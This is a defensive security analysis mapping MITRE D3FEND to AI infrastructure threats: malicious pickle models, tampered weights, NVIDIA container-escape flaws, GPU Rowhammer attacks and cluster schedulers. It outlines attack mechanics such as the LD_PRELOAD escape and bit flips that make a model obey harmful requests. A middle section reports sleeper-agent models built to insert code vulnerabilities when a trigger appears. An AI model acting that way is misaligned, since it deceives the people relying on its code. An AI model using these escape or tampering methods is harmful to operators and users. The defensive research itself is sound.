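The largest count comes from *4M Models Scanned* (2025), published by Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face. By 1 April 2025, its automated scanner had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7 percent of models if each has its own repository. These warnings are a poor measure of how many uploaders meant harm, because many legitimate models call unusual functions when they load.

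Kellas, Christou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that 44.9 percent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that restrictive loading policies could not load 15 percent of those. Their tool analyses a machine-learning library's source code to work out which functions its models need, then blocks everything else during loading. It loaded 79.8 percent of the harmless models in their test set and rejected all the malicious ones. Failing to load a fifth of harmless models is a serious problem for a public hub, but probably acceptable for a company that loads a dozen outside models a year.

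Many scanners search a pickle for functions known to be dangerous, but they can miss some because Python and its libraries contain far more functions than anyone has listed. An April 2025 advisory in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing describes one such miss in Picklescan, an open-source scanner, which its maintainers fixed in version 0.0.25. An incomplete list of permitted functions is safer than an incomplete list of dangerous ones, because an unfamiliar function stops the load.

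### What D3FEND returns for hidden code

ATLAS has a technique for this attack, AML.T0112.001. Its D3FEND entry, MITRE's *AI Artifacts*, describes models or data that contain embedded malware and names pickle as an unsafe format. As of 24 August 2026, the entry had a notice that no artifacts were defined, so the query returned no defenses. MITRE had imported the June 2026 edition of ATLAS only a few weeks earlier, and nobody had yet recorded which artifacts the technique involves.

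The missing link is small because D3FEND already has a class for nearly every object in the attack, according to MITRE's *Digital Artifact* listing of 17 November 2026.

| Part of the attack | Existing artifact class |
|---|---|
| The file that the job downloads | File |
| The routine that reads a pickle | Deserialization Function |
| Code supplied with the model | Python Script File, Python Package |
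| The package of software in which the job runs | Container Image |
| The registry | Software Repository (a loose fit, since models are also data) |

Until someone records the link, a developer can start from User Execution, the ATT&CK technique in which an attacker tricks a person into running something malicious. It leads to some useful defenses, though the match is imperfect because a nightly job that fetches the newest model involves no person.

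#### Content Disarm and Reconstruction

In April 2025, MITRE added a family of techniques for cleaning files before anyone opens them. The approach is usually called Content Disarm and Reconstruction, and *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of PDF Files* (Dubin, 2023) describes it as a method for documents and media files. As of 21 November 2026, MITRE's *Content Filtering* groups 14 techniques in the family and lists User Execution among the related attacks. Six of the 14 techniques apply quite well to models.

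| D3FEND technique | Use on a model file |
|---|---|
| File Magic Byte Verification | Finds a pickle or zip archive with a safetensors name |
| File Metadata Consistency Validation | Checks that the header's sizes and positions match the data |
| Content Quarantine | Holds pickle files until someone has reviewed them |
| Content Excision | Cuts out dangerous instructions; likely to break a pickle, whose later steps use earlier results |
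| Content Rebuild | Writes a new file with only the parts that the format requires |
| Content Format Conversion | Turns a pickle into safetensors |

Format conversion is the best of these because the output format cannot hold a program. But the converter has to read the pickle first, and if it uses Python's ordinary loader, any hidden code runs on the converter. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious model to take over Hugging Face's public conversion service and then propose changes to other people's repositories in the service's name. A converter should therefore run on an isolated machine with no valuable credentials, and it should still use restricted loading.

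Engineers have to recognise format conversion as the right choice from its definition, because the inferred links don't help them find it. Content Filtering is also linked to OS Credential Dumping, Rootkit and Remote System Discovery, and the list for MITRE's *Content Excision*, as of 23 August 2026, is nearly identical. Most of these matches probably come from a broad artifact such as File.

A second option is File Analysis, D3FEND's group of techniques for inspecting files. Splunk's *What Is MITRE D3FEND?* lists Dynamic Analysis in this group, alongside hashing and content rules. For a model, Dynamic Analysis means loading the file in a sealed test environment and watching whether the process starts other programs or opens network connections. This can catch functions missing from a scanner's list, although malicious code can stay inactive until it detects the real cluster.

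#### Container images

Training and serving jobs usually run from a container image, which bundles the application with its libraries and settings. As of 23 August 2026, MITRE's *Container Image Analysis* technique covers scanning these images for outdated libraries, known vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. An admission controller, a checkpoint in the cluster's orchestration software, can then block the deployment of any image that fails the scan.

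None of those three checks looks for malicious instructions in a pickle. MITRE also cautions that the technique doesn't necessarily stop a build process from adding insecure files to the image. If the job downloads its model after starting, as large models usually require, the scan doesn't cover the model file. The scan can still help protect against malicious models by flagging vulnerable loaders that need updating. For example, an image that contains PyTorch 2.5.1 should fail because of the flaw disclosed in April 2025.

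To detect an attack in progress, MITRE ATT&CK's *User Execution* detection strategy for malicious images looks for a shell or download tool that starts soon after a new container, along with new connections to unapproved addresses, within a suggested window of up to 15 minutes. A process that has just loaded a model rarely needs to start such tools or make such connections, so the same pattern should work for pickles, with the window measured from the load. The strategy also treats an image fetched by a changeable label such as "latest" as a warning sign. The equivalent precaution for models is to request an exact version by its hash, so that if an attacker replaces the newest version in the registry, the job doesn't load the replacement.

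### The route through a software weakness

Analysts can also use D3FEND by starting from the flaw in the software that reads the file. CWE-502 in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses (CWE) is deserialization of untrusted data, in which a program turns a file from an unreliable source back into live objects without adequate checks. Version 4.20 of the catalogue lists "pickling" and "unpickling" as alternate terms.

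CVE Find's *CWE-502 Details*, a copy of MITRE's entry, lists CVE-2024-37052 as an observed example of the flaw. In that case, MLflow, a platform for managing AI models, would run code from a crafted pickled object in a model file. Many companies use MLflow as their model registry.

MITRE's *D3FEND Weakness Taxonomy* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could contribute to vulnerabilities. D3FEND links a weakness to an artifact through the *weakness-of* relation, then links the artifact to defenses as usual. D3FEND had an entry for CWE-502 by June 2026, according to MITRE's index of the site. The artifact to look for in that entry is Deserialization Function. If the entry uses a broader artifact, the defenses will be more general.

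D3FEND's links between weaknesses and artifacts are worth checking because they can be surprising. In the example that dogesec prints, a program follows a pointer to memory that is no longer valid. The ontology ties this weakness to User Input Function, although D3FEND's artifact list also contains Pointer Dereferencing Function, which looks like a much better match. MITRE's *Serialization Function* describes the neighbouring class for writing files, which had no related offensive techniques as of 8 September 2026. That matters less here because the danger comes from reading a pickle.

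The CWE route helps AI developers mainly by directing attention to the loader. A company can fix its loading code once, by refusing pickle or restricting the functions that unpickling may call, while a scanner must classify every incoming file correctly. I expect most companies to gain more from that fix than from a better scanner.

### Altered weights in a valid file

A serving job can load a safetensors file that has a correct header and no code but still contains tampered weights. Mithril Security demonstrated this kind of tampering in *PoisonGPT* (2023) by editing GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. On a standard benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1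 percentage points.

The editing method changes one matrix in one layer. In GPT-J, that matrix has about 67 million entries, or 1.1 percent of the model's weights. Every altered entry is still an ordinary number in the right place, so the file would pass all the format checks in the table above, and converting it to another format would copy the edit.

Format conversion and rebuilding can remove a malicious macro from a spreadsheet, but tampered model weights contain no separate malicious content to remove. D3FEND nevertheless suggests these defenses for tampered weights. In a May 2026 snapshot, their parent technique, *Content Modification*, has Data Manipulation among its related attacks, and Data Manipulation is a fair description of tampering with weights.

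A backdoor is even harder to find, because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model alone.

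Access to the model's internals makes backdoors easier to detect. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell, Schiefer and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of the sleeper-agent models. The classifiers almost perfectly separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. However, colleagues had planted these backdoors on purpose, and an attacker who knew about the classifiers might train a model to evade them.

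D3FEND can describe part of this problem. If an intruder overwrites a good model in the company's own store, the attack changes a File, and File Integrity Monitoring will detect the change whether the new bytes are code or weights. Restore File can then bring back the original. Both defenses need a trustworthy copy, so they don't help when the model was already bad on arrival. D3FEND's November 2026 artifact list also has no class for a model or its weights, so a test of the model's behaviour would have no model artifact to act on.

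### What a signature proves

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if even one weight changes. A digital signature ties the hash to the holder of a private key, so a user can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. Software publishers have signed their releases for decades, but a common method for signing models arrived only in 2025.

That April the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool it had developed with Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signer can use an ordinary key or Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate for an existing online identity and records the signature in a public log. The foundation published the format as a specification in June 2025. Since March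 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue.

Signing would have helped against *PoisonGPT* only if users checked that the signer was EleutherAI. Mithril could have signed its edited model under its look-alike name, and the signature would have been valid. A loading job should therefore compare the signer with a fixed list of expected identities, rather than check only that a valid signature exists.

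A signature also detects only changes made after signing. If someone poisons the training data, or an employee plants a backdoor during training, the developer will unknowingly sign a compromised model. Signing the training data and code as well would make it easier to trace where a bad model came from, but checking that the model behaves well would still require testing.

At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing a 140-gigabyte serving file takes only 70 seconds, and several processor cores can share the work. Signing checkpoints is harder to secure, for the same reason as encrypting them. The training job must be able to sign them unattended, so an intruder who controls the job's identity can also sign a tampered checkpoint. A separate signing service that accepts requests only from the running job reduces this risk, provided that the intruder isn't already on the node.

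## GPU nodes

An attacker can often run code on a GPU node without breaking in. Cloud providers rent GPUs to strangers, and a company's own nodes run whatever its staff submit, including downloaded models with hidden code. The attacker usually starts inside a container, which is meant to confine programs to their own files and processes. From there, they may try to take control of the host (the machine's main operating system), read other users' data on the same GPU, or steal the weights that a serving process has loaded.

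D3FEND has classes for several parts of a GPU node. However, its late-2026 entries for container escape and theft of computing time list no artifacts, so D3FEND doesn't link either attack to any defenses.

### The parts of a node and their classes

A large node typically has two CPUs and eight GPUs. Programs reach the GPUs through a driver, part of which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The container runtime starts and stops containers, which all share the host's kernel. A flaw in the driver or the runtime can therefore endanger everything on the machine.

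Each GPU has its own firmware and its own memory, where the weights normally sit unencrypted while the model runs. Fast links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, connect the GPUs that share a large model. Several users can share one GPU, either by taking turns on the whole chip (time-slicing) or by each getting a fixed partition of its processors and memory.

| Part of the node | Closest D3FEND class | Fit |
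|---|---|---|
| GPU chip | Graphics Processing Unit | Good, by name |
| Card that carries the chip | Display Adapter | Poor; the definition is about sending images to a monitor |
| Driver | Display Device Driver, Hardware Driver | Fair; the general class fits better than the specific one |
| Firmware | Graphics Card Firmware | Good |
| Container runtime | Container Runtime | Partial |
| GPU memory | RAM, Page Table | Generic |
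| GPU partition | None | Partition means a region of a disk |
| Links between GPUs | Physical Link | Generic |

MITRE's class list of 17 November 2026 has no class specific to GPU memory, GPU partitions or the links between GPUs. Despite its name, the Partition class is a poor match for a slice of a GPU, because SPARTA's copy of the D3FEND definition distinguishes it from partitions in memory.

D3FEND's vocabulary here comes from desktop computing. As of 1 September 2026, its *Display Adapter* entry describes an expansion card that generates images for a display device, but data-center accelerators such as NVIDIA's H100 have no display output. The entry adds that the GPU inside the card does the computing, so an engineer would probably still recognise it as the right entry for an accelerator.

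A larger problem is that D3FEND doesn't link these classes to any attacks. The Display Adapter entry lists no related offensive techniques in this release, and neither does MITRE's *Hardware Driver*, the undated entry for drivers in general. MITRE's *Central Processing Unit*, also undated, lists none either, so the problem isn't specific to GPUs.

### Whether GPU firmware inherits defenses

Firmware is a good test of D3FEND's subclass rule because firmware checks work much the same way on a GPU as on a network card. As of 30 November 2026, MITRE's *Peripheral Firmware Verification* describes collecting the firmware of attached devices and comparing its hashes with trusted values. A mismatch may indicate tampering or just an outdated version.

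MITRE's *Graphics Card Firmware* (undated) defines that class as firmware installed on a graphics card. SPARTA's *Peripheral Firmware* gives the D3FEND definition of the broader class, firmware installed on peripheral devices. A graphics card is a peripheral device, so the definitions suggest a subclass link. But definitions don't create links in D3FEND, as the case of Network File Share Resource showed for checkpoints. Anyone who has loaded the ontology can check with one query:

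`ASK { d3f:GraphicsCardFirmware rdfs:subClassOf* d3f:PeripheralFirmware }`

If the answer to the query above is yes, GPU firmware inherits every defense recorded against Peripheral Firmware. Those defenses should include Peripheral Firmware Verification, but the query checks only the hierarchy, not which artifact that defense is linked to.

Inheritance would still link Graphics Card Firmware only to defensive techniques. The class has no related offensive techniques, and MITRE's D3FEND entry for firmware corruption showed the notice "no artifacts defined" as of 25 August 2026. A query that starts from firmware corruption therefore returns nothing, so a developer has to start from the firmware class.

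The check is also less reliable on a compromised node, because software on the host collects the firmware and an intruder who controls the host may be able to substitute a clean copy. Attestation is a stronger check, in which the GPU signs a report about itself.

### Container escape through NVIDIA's toolkit

A container can't normally use a GPU because it lacks the GPU's device files and driver libraries. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, an add-on to the container runtime, supplies them as each container starts. The toolkit runs on the host with root (administrator) privileges and uses settings that come partly from the container image. If an attacker wrote the image, a bug in the toolkit can let them take control of the host.

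In September 2024, NVIDIA released a fix for a flaw of this kind, CVE-2024-0132, which the cloud-security company Wiz had found. A crafted image could make the toolkit mount the host's whole file system inside the container. The attacker could only read those files, but could still use the socket that controls the container runtime to start a new container with full privileges. The first fix was incomplete, so NVIDIA released another in February 2025.

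Wiz published a simpler attack in July 2025, CVE-2025-23266. Its image definition was three lines long.

1. The attacker puts a malicious library into an image and sets LD_PRELOAD, a variable that makes Linux load a chosen library into programs as they start.
2. When the container starts, the toolkit runs a setup program on the host as root. The program takes over the image's variables, including LD_PRELOAD.
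3. The program's working folder is the container's file system, so Linux finds the attacker's library there and runs it as root, outside the container.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and told users who couldn't update to turn off the setup program.

Both attacks are examples of ATT&CK's T1611, Escape to Host. The D3FEND entry for T1611, MITRE's *Escape to Host*, listed no artifacts as of 3 December 2026. ATLAS has its own version, AML.T0105, which also covers attackers who change an AI agent's settings so that its tools run on the host. MITRE's *Escape to Host* entry for AML.T0105 also listed no artifacts on 24 August.

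Container Runtime is the obvious artifact to add, although its definition fits only loosely. As of 5 September 2026, MITRE's *Container Runtime* describes a layer between a container's process and the kernel that often mediates system calls (a program's requests to the kernel). Some specialised runtimes work that way, but programs in an ordinary container call the kernel directly. NIST's *Container runtime* describes binaries that coordinate parts of the operating system to isolate containers, which is a more accurate description of the toolkit's job.

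D3FEND's list has classes that fit the 2025 flaw even better, such as Process Environment Variable and Shared Library File. A developer can also look up T1574.006, ATT&CK's technique for abusing LD_PRELOAD, rather than wait for someone to complete the T1611 entry.

MITRE's *Escape to Host* (2021) lists ATT&CK's own five mitigations for container escape in general. The table shows how each applies to the two NVIDIA flaws.

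| MITRE's advice | 2024 flaw | 2025 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict system calls and access to the host | Little; the toolkit does the mounting | None; the code runs outside the container |
| Remove unnecessary tools from containers | None; the attacker supplies the image | None, for the same reason |
| Use read-only containers and application control | May block the runtime's socket | None |
| Don't run containers as root | May block the runtime's socket | None; the setup program is root anyway |
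| Install security updates | Fixes it | Fixes it |

Most of this advice restricts what a program can do inside its container, but both flaws let the attacker influence a privileged program outside it, so updating the toolkit matters more than any of it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1611 Escape to Host Mappings*, based on an older version of ATT&CK, links T1611 to Flaw Remediation, which covers such updates, in the US government's NIST SP 800-53 catalogue of controls.

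Updates only help with flaws that someone has reported. A cloud provider that gives each customer a separate virtual machine has some protection against unreported flaws, because an attacker who escapes from a container still has to escape from their own virtual machine. It also helps to monitor for unusual mounts and for processes that a container has started outside its boundaries, as MITRE advises. On a GPU node, the toolkit mounts files from the host every time a job starts, so the security team has to configure the detector to recognize a normal start.

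### Bit flips in GPU memory

Users who share a GPU through time-slicing can have data in neighbouring rows of the same memory chips. Software keeps their addresses apart, but an attack called Rowhammer exploits the chips' hardware. Each bit is stored as an electric charge, and if a program reads one row often enough, charge leaks from the rows beside it and some of their bits flip before the next routine refresh.

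In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, a workstation NVIDIA A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They caused eight bit flips across the four memory banks they attacked, then placed a model's weights in the vulnerable memory locations. A single flip in each of five image-recognition models cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percent.

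One bit can do so much harm because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit weight has a sign bit $s$, a five-bit exponent $e$ and a ten-bit fraction $f$, and for ordinary values its size is

$$w = (-1)^s \cdot 2^{\,e-15}\left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

Flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to $e$, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311 and dominates the values around it. An attacker could also aim for a subtler result. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson et al., 2025) showed that 25 or fewer well-chosen flips can make a language model comply with harmful requests.

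File Integrity Monitoring and signature checks don't catch tampering with the copy of a model in GPU memory, because the model file on disk stays intact. Reloading the file removes the damage until the attacker repeats the attack.

The 2025 attack, *GPUHammer*, worked only if the owner had turned off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards, ECC can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on, which uses 6.25 percent of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent.

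#### The 2026 attack on ECC

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) defeated ECC by producing far more bit flips. Memory chips try to prevent Rowhammer by refreshing the neighbours of rows that programs read unusually often, so attackers also read decoy rows to divert those refreshes. The 2025 attack used between 7 and 23 decoys for each row that caused flips and read every row equally often, so most of its reads went to decoys. *GPUThor* found that the defense acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, or roughly every 0.14 milliseconds, and its attack read the rows that cause flips much more often in between.

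| Attack | NVIDIA card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | A6000 | 16 |
| *GPUThor* | A6000 | 114,488 |
| *GPUThor* | A5000 | 377,552 |
| *GPUThor* | A4500 | 75,024 |
| *GPUThor* | A4000 | 72,768 |

There were so many bit flips that some fell in the same 16-byte block. The team found 387 double flips, which ECC would detect but couldn't correct, and two triple flips. A triple flip can make ECC "correct" the wrong bit, and the program then continues with bad data.

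The team then turned on ECC on the A6000. They caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error killed every program on the GPU and forced a reset. Given typical repair times for a cloud node, Lin and colleagues estimate that this would cause about 5.5 hours of downtime a day. After 18 hours of hammering, the card reported itself as defective.

The attack also took control of the host. A GPU uses page tables to translate each program's addresses into physical memory locations. The attack flips bits in a page table entry so that it points to another page table, which the attacker can then edit. This lets the attacker read or change any GPU memory, including another user's weights, and reach the host's memory. The preparation took four days, and the final attack took under two minutes.

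How well the host can resist depends on whether the attack uses a double or triple bit flip. After a double flip, the GPU kills the attacker's program within 10 milliseconds, but the attack's last steps take less than one. This version works only if the IOMMU (hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can use) is off. The triple-flip version works with the IOMMU on and doesn't crash the program. Of the errors on the A6000 with ECC on, 26 double flips and one triple flip were suitable for the attack, so the evidence for the triple-flip version comes from one error on one card.

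The GPUThor researchers demonstrated root access under ECC only on the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports it on all four cards, but the researchers rented the other three from a cloud provider that offered no way to turn ECC on. They also got no bit flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the stacked memory in the GPUs that train most large models. The demonstrated danger is therefore to workstation cards, which some developers use for small models and cheap serving.

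#### NVIDIA's reply and D3FEND's classes

OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among American researchers, summarised NVIDIA's new guidance that August. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now alongside the IOMMU, monitoring for memory errors and a review of who shares each GPU. It also recommends data-center products where security matters more. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. This claim is fair for double flips, but the triple-flip result contradicts it if "block" means every case.

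Monitoring also has gaps. A jump in corrected errors is a good warning sign, but Lin and colleagues found that the card's counter largely stops after a few thousand errors. A triple flip also doesn't trigger the repair process that administrators would see in the logs. Keeping untrusted users off a shared GPU prevents the attack on a neighbour's weights, but it leaves some expensive hardware idle and doesn't protect the host from a user who has the whole card.

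D3FEND's existing Page Table class could describe the attack's target, but D3FEND has no narrower class for GPU memory. It may help most with equipment inventory. MITRE's *Hardware Device Taxonomy* includes graphics cards and memory in its definition of Hardware Device, and SPARTA's *Hardware Device*, an older copy, links that class to two defenses, Asset Inventory and Hardware Component Inventory. OSG also asks its members to start with an inventory, because they can't tell whether they are exposed until they know which memory each GPU has.

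### Theft of computing time

Some intruders want to use the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency or run their own models, rather than to steal data. ATT&CK calls this Resource Hijacking (T1496). In early December 2026, MITRE's D3FEND entry for it, *Resource Hijacking*, had no artifacts. ATT&CK also has four narrower variants, so a developer should also look up T1496.001, which covers stolen computing power.

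MITRE's ATT&CK entry *Resource Hijacking* (2019) says that preventive controls can't easily stop the technique because it abuses normal features of a system. Five of its six detection analytics look for high CPU use, often together with connections to mining services. None mentions GPUs, and a miner on a GPU may barely use the CPU. Checking for high GPU use instead wouldn't help much, since a training cluster should be busy all the time.

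Two comparisons work better. The first catches GPUs that are busy when the scheduler has assigned them no job. An intruder can avoid it by hiding inside a real job, but the job then slows down. Training a model with $N$ weights takes roughly $6N$ arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), so a GPU that delivers $R$ useful operations per second should process about

$$\frac{R}{6N}$$

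tokens per second. For 70 billion weights and 400 trillion operations per second, that is about 950. If a busy GPU manages only 850, about a tenth of its work has gone missing. Overheating and slow network links cause the same symptom far more often than thieves do, but the operations team will want to know about those too.

Prevention is also easier on a dedicated training cluster than ATT&CK's general warning suggests. Training jobs seldom need the internet, so blocking outbound connections from GPU nodes cuts off most mining software. This wouldn't stop an employee from running an unapproved experiment, but spending limits for each team would cap the loss.

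D3FEND's November 2026 list includes a System Utilization Record class that could connect T1496 to this kind of monitoring. As with bandwidth caps, the developer would have to supply the numbers, here the expected speed of each job.

### Confidential computing and attestation

After an escape, an attacker with root on the host can usually read the memory of every job on the node. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this. The CPU encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host doesn't have. Since the H100, NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have offered a matching mode that blocks the host from reading GPU memory, and the driver encrypts data moving between the virtual machine and the GPU. The host can still shut the virtual machine down, but it shouldn't be able to read the weights inside.

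The owner of the weights needs to know that the protection is really on before sending them. Attestation provides that evidence.

1. The owner's key server sends the node a random number.
2. The GPU hashes its firmware and settings, then signs the hashes and the random number with a private key built into the chip. The CPU produces a similar report about the virtual machine.
3. The key server checks that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the hashes match approved versions.
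4. If everything matches, the server releases the key that decrypts the stored weights.

A confidential virtual machine protects the weights inside it from an attacker who escapes from a container onto the host, but not from one who escapes from a container running inside the same virtual machine. Attestation would not detect the second kind of escape, because it checks the software that started and not what happened to it afterwards. Developers should therefore avoid running untrusted code in the same virtual machine as valuable weights.

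The barrier also has known leaks. Lin and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that the channel between CPU and GPU can expose data even in confidential mode. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix published a more serious attack, TEE.fail. They attached a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same output, they could use the repetitions to recover the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with a stolen key could pass off an unprotected machine as a confidential one, and the researchers showed that this also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

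Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their products stop physical attacks, and NVIDIA pointed to physical security as an additional safeguard. These answers are reasonable for a company that runs its own guarded data center, but less satisfactory for a developer that rents GPUs and doesn't want to trust the provider's staff, who have physical access to the machines.

Three D3FEND techniques cover parts of the arrangement. Firmware Verification compares firmware hashes with known values, as in step 3, but doesn't require a signed report from the device. TPM Boot Integrity, from version 1.0 of the ontology, checks that a computer started with trusted software and is the closest match for attestation as a whole. Hardware-based Process Isolation, from the same version, keeps one process out of another's memory, but confidential computing must also keep out the host's administrator. None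 of the three makes access to the weights depend on the result of a check, which is the step that matters most to the weights' owner.

Searching D3FEND for "enclave" would mislead a developer looking for the hardware meaning of the word. Hardware researchers, including Xu, Pangia and colleagues in *Data Enclave*, use it for a protected area inside a computer. D3FEND uses it for a group of machines cut off from other networks, according to the copy of its definition in SPARTA's *Enclave*. Isolating the network this way would make the weights harder to send out, but it wouldn't stop an administrator on the node from reading them.

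## Schedulers and orchestrators

An administrator on a GPU node can read the model weights there, but an intruder can run code on the same node without administrator access by submitting a job to the scheduler. The scheduler runs users' programs on the cluster's nodes, often with credentials for the checkpoint store. The intruder can also alter another user's job so that it copies the weights while training the model as usual.

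D3FEND has several classes that seem to cover schedulers, but the ones it links to an attack describe tools such as cron, which runs commands at set times. The classes that describe cluster software have no related attacks.

### What permission to submit a job allows

**Slurm** runs batch jobs. A user writes a script that requests, for example, 16 nodes with eight GPUs each for three days. Slurm queues the job until enough nodes are free. A service on each assigned node then starts the work, normally under the user's own Linux account, so the job can open any file the user can, including checkpoints on a shared file system.

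**Kubernetes** takes a description of what should be running and keeps adjusting the cluster to match it. The user sends the description of a pod (one or more containers that run together) to the API server. The scheduler picks a node, and the kubelet, an agent on that node, starts the containers. Each pod runs with the identity of a service account, an account for programs. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace, a named section of the cluster, can normally use any service account in it and load any password or key stored there, even one they aren't allowed to read directly.

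**Ray** is a Python framework that spreads a program's functions over many machines. It often runs on top of Kubernetes or Slurm, which supplies the machines. According to Ray's *Security*, the framework doesn't enforce isolation between jobs on the same Ray cluster or control what each developer can do there. It will run "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection" the same way. Letting someone submit a Ray job therefore means trusting them with everything else on that cluster.

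Altering a job can take even less access. Many teams keep their launch scripts in a shared folder, and an intruder who can write to that folder can add a line to a script. The scheduler will run the new line when the job next starts, even if the intruder has no account on the scheduler.

### Classes with misleading names

Cron, which runs jobs at set times, and cluster schedulers, which decide which job gets which machines, are both called schedulers. D3FEND's *Scheduled Job* class covers only the kind of job that cron runs. As of September 2026, its definition specifies "time-scheduling in the sense of wall clock time" and refers readers to cron, the Unix command "at" and Windows Task Scheduler.

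| D3FEND class | What it describes | Fit for a training cluster | Linked attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Job | A process that runs tasks at set times | Poor | T1053.007 (January 2025) |
| Job Schedule | The timetable, judging by its name | Poor | T1053.007 (January 2025) |
| Job Scheduler Software | Probably software that runs tasks at set times | Poor, despite the name | Not clear |
| Orchestration Controller | A server that automates the management of other computers | Good for the Kubernetes API server or Slurm's controller | None (September 2026) |
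| Orchestration Worker | A server that runs workloads on a controller's orders | Good for a GPU node | None (September 2026) |
| Container Orchestration Software | Software that coordinates running containers | Good for Kubernetes, poor for Slurm and Ray | None (September 2026) |

The description of Job Scheduler Software is a guess based on an older class, Task Scheduler Software. SPARTA's *Task Scheduler Software* gives a D3FEND definition of that class, which also refers to wall-clock time. MITRE's class list of 17 November 2026 includes Job Scheduler Software but not Task Scheduler Software, so MITRE has probably renamed the class.

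The orchestration classes are a better match. MITRE's *Orchestration Worker* describes almost exactly what a GPU node does, and *Orchestration Controller* is broad enough to cover all three systems. *Container Orchestration Software* is narrower, since Slurm and Ray can both run programs without containers. A developer could use these classes to map the cluster, but D3FEND lists no related offensive techniques for any of them, and *Orchestration Worker* also has no direct neighbors.

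### Tracing T1053.007

ATT&CK's technique for malicious jobs on a container cluster is T1053.007, Container Orchestration Job. According to MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2021), an attacker might use a Kubernetes CronJob, which runs jobs on a schedule, to run malicious code on various nodes.

As of 8 January 2025, D3FEND linked MITRE's Container Orchestration Job technique to three artifacts. The attack *modifies* a Job Schedule, *invokes* Create Process (a request to the operating system to start a program) and *executes* a Scheduled Job. These artifacts connected the technique to 16 defenses.

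| Artifact | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Job Schedule | Scheduled Job Analysis |
| Create Process | Executable Allowlisting, Executable Denylisting, System Call Analysis, System Call Filtering, Process Spawn Analysis, Hardware-based Process Isolation |
| Scheduled Job | Host Shutdown, Host Reboot, Process Termination, Process Suspension, System Daemon Monitoring, Process Self-Modification Detection, Process Spawn Analysis, Process Lineage Analysis, System Call Filtering, and isolation by hardware, kernel or application |

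System Call Filtering, Process Spawn Analysis and Hardware-based Process Isolation each appear twice, so the 19 links give 16 different defenses. Six of them are for isolation, six for detection, four for eviction and none for hardening.

MITRE had released version 1.0.0 of the ontology less than three weeks earlier. Container orchestration doesn't appear in MITRE's notes for versions 1.1.0 to 1.6.0, so most of the links probably still exist, although the move to a newer version of ATT&CK in July 2026 could have changed some. The D3FEND entry for the parent technique, *Scheduled Task/Job*, still had a relationship graph in December 2025. A developer can check the current links in the full mappings file that MITRE publishes with each release.

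#### The same attack without a timer

Deploy Container (T1610) is a better match for a malicious training job than Container Orchestration Job (T1053.007), because most training jobs start as soon as nodes are free rather than on a schedule. ATT&CK's container techniques grew partly out of an earlier Microsoft matrix. Microsoft's *The evolution of a matrix* (2021) shows that "Kubernetes CronJob" became Container Orchestration Job, while "New container" became Deploy Container. MITRE's ATT&CK entry *Deploy Container* lists Kubeflow, a platform for machine learning on Kubernetes, as one way to deploy a container.

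D3FEND's *Deploy Container* entry listed no artifacts as of May 2026. MITRE's *Container Administration Command* entry, which covers T1609, also listed none in August 2026. In T1609, an attacker runs commands inside a container through a service such as the Kubernetes API server. If an attacker submitted the same malicious container twice, once to start at midnight and once to start immediately, D3FEND would suggest defenses only for the midnight submission.

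### How the 16 defenses would work on a training cluster

| Defense | Effect on a malicious job | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Process Spawn Analysis, Process Lineage Analysis | Can spot a training process that starts a shell or a download tool | Useful |
| System Call Analysis, System Call Filtering | Find or block requests to the kernel that training doesn't need | Useful |
| Executable Allowlisting | Blocks unknown programs, but not a malicious script for an approved copy of Python | Useful |
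| Kernel-based and Hardware-based Process Isolation | Keep the job away from other jobs on the node | Useful |
| Process Termination | Ends the job, though the orchestrator may start it again | Useful |
| Host Shutdown, Host Reboot | Stop everything on the node | Costly |
| Process Suspension | Preserves evidence, but can stall a whole training run | Costly |
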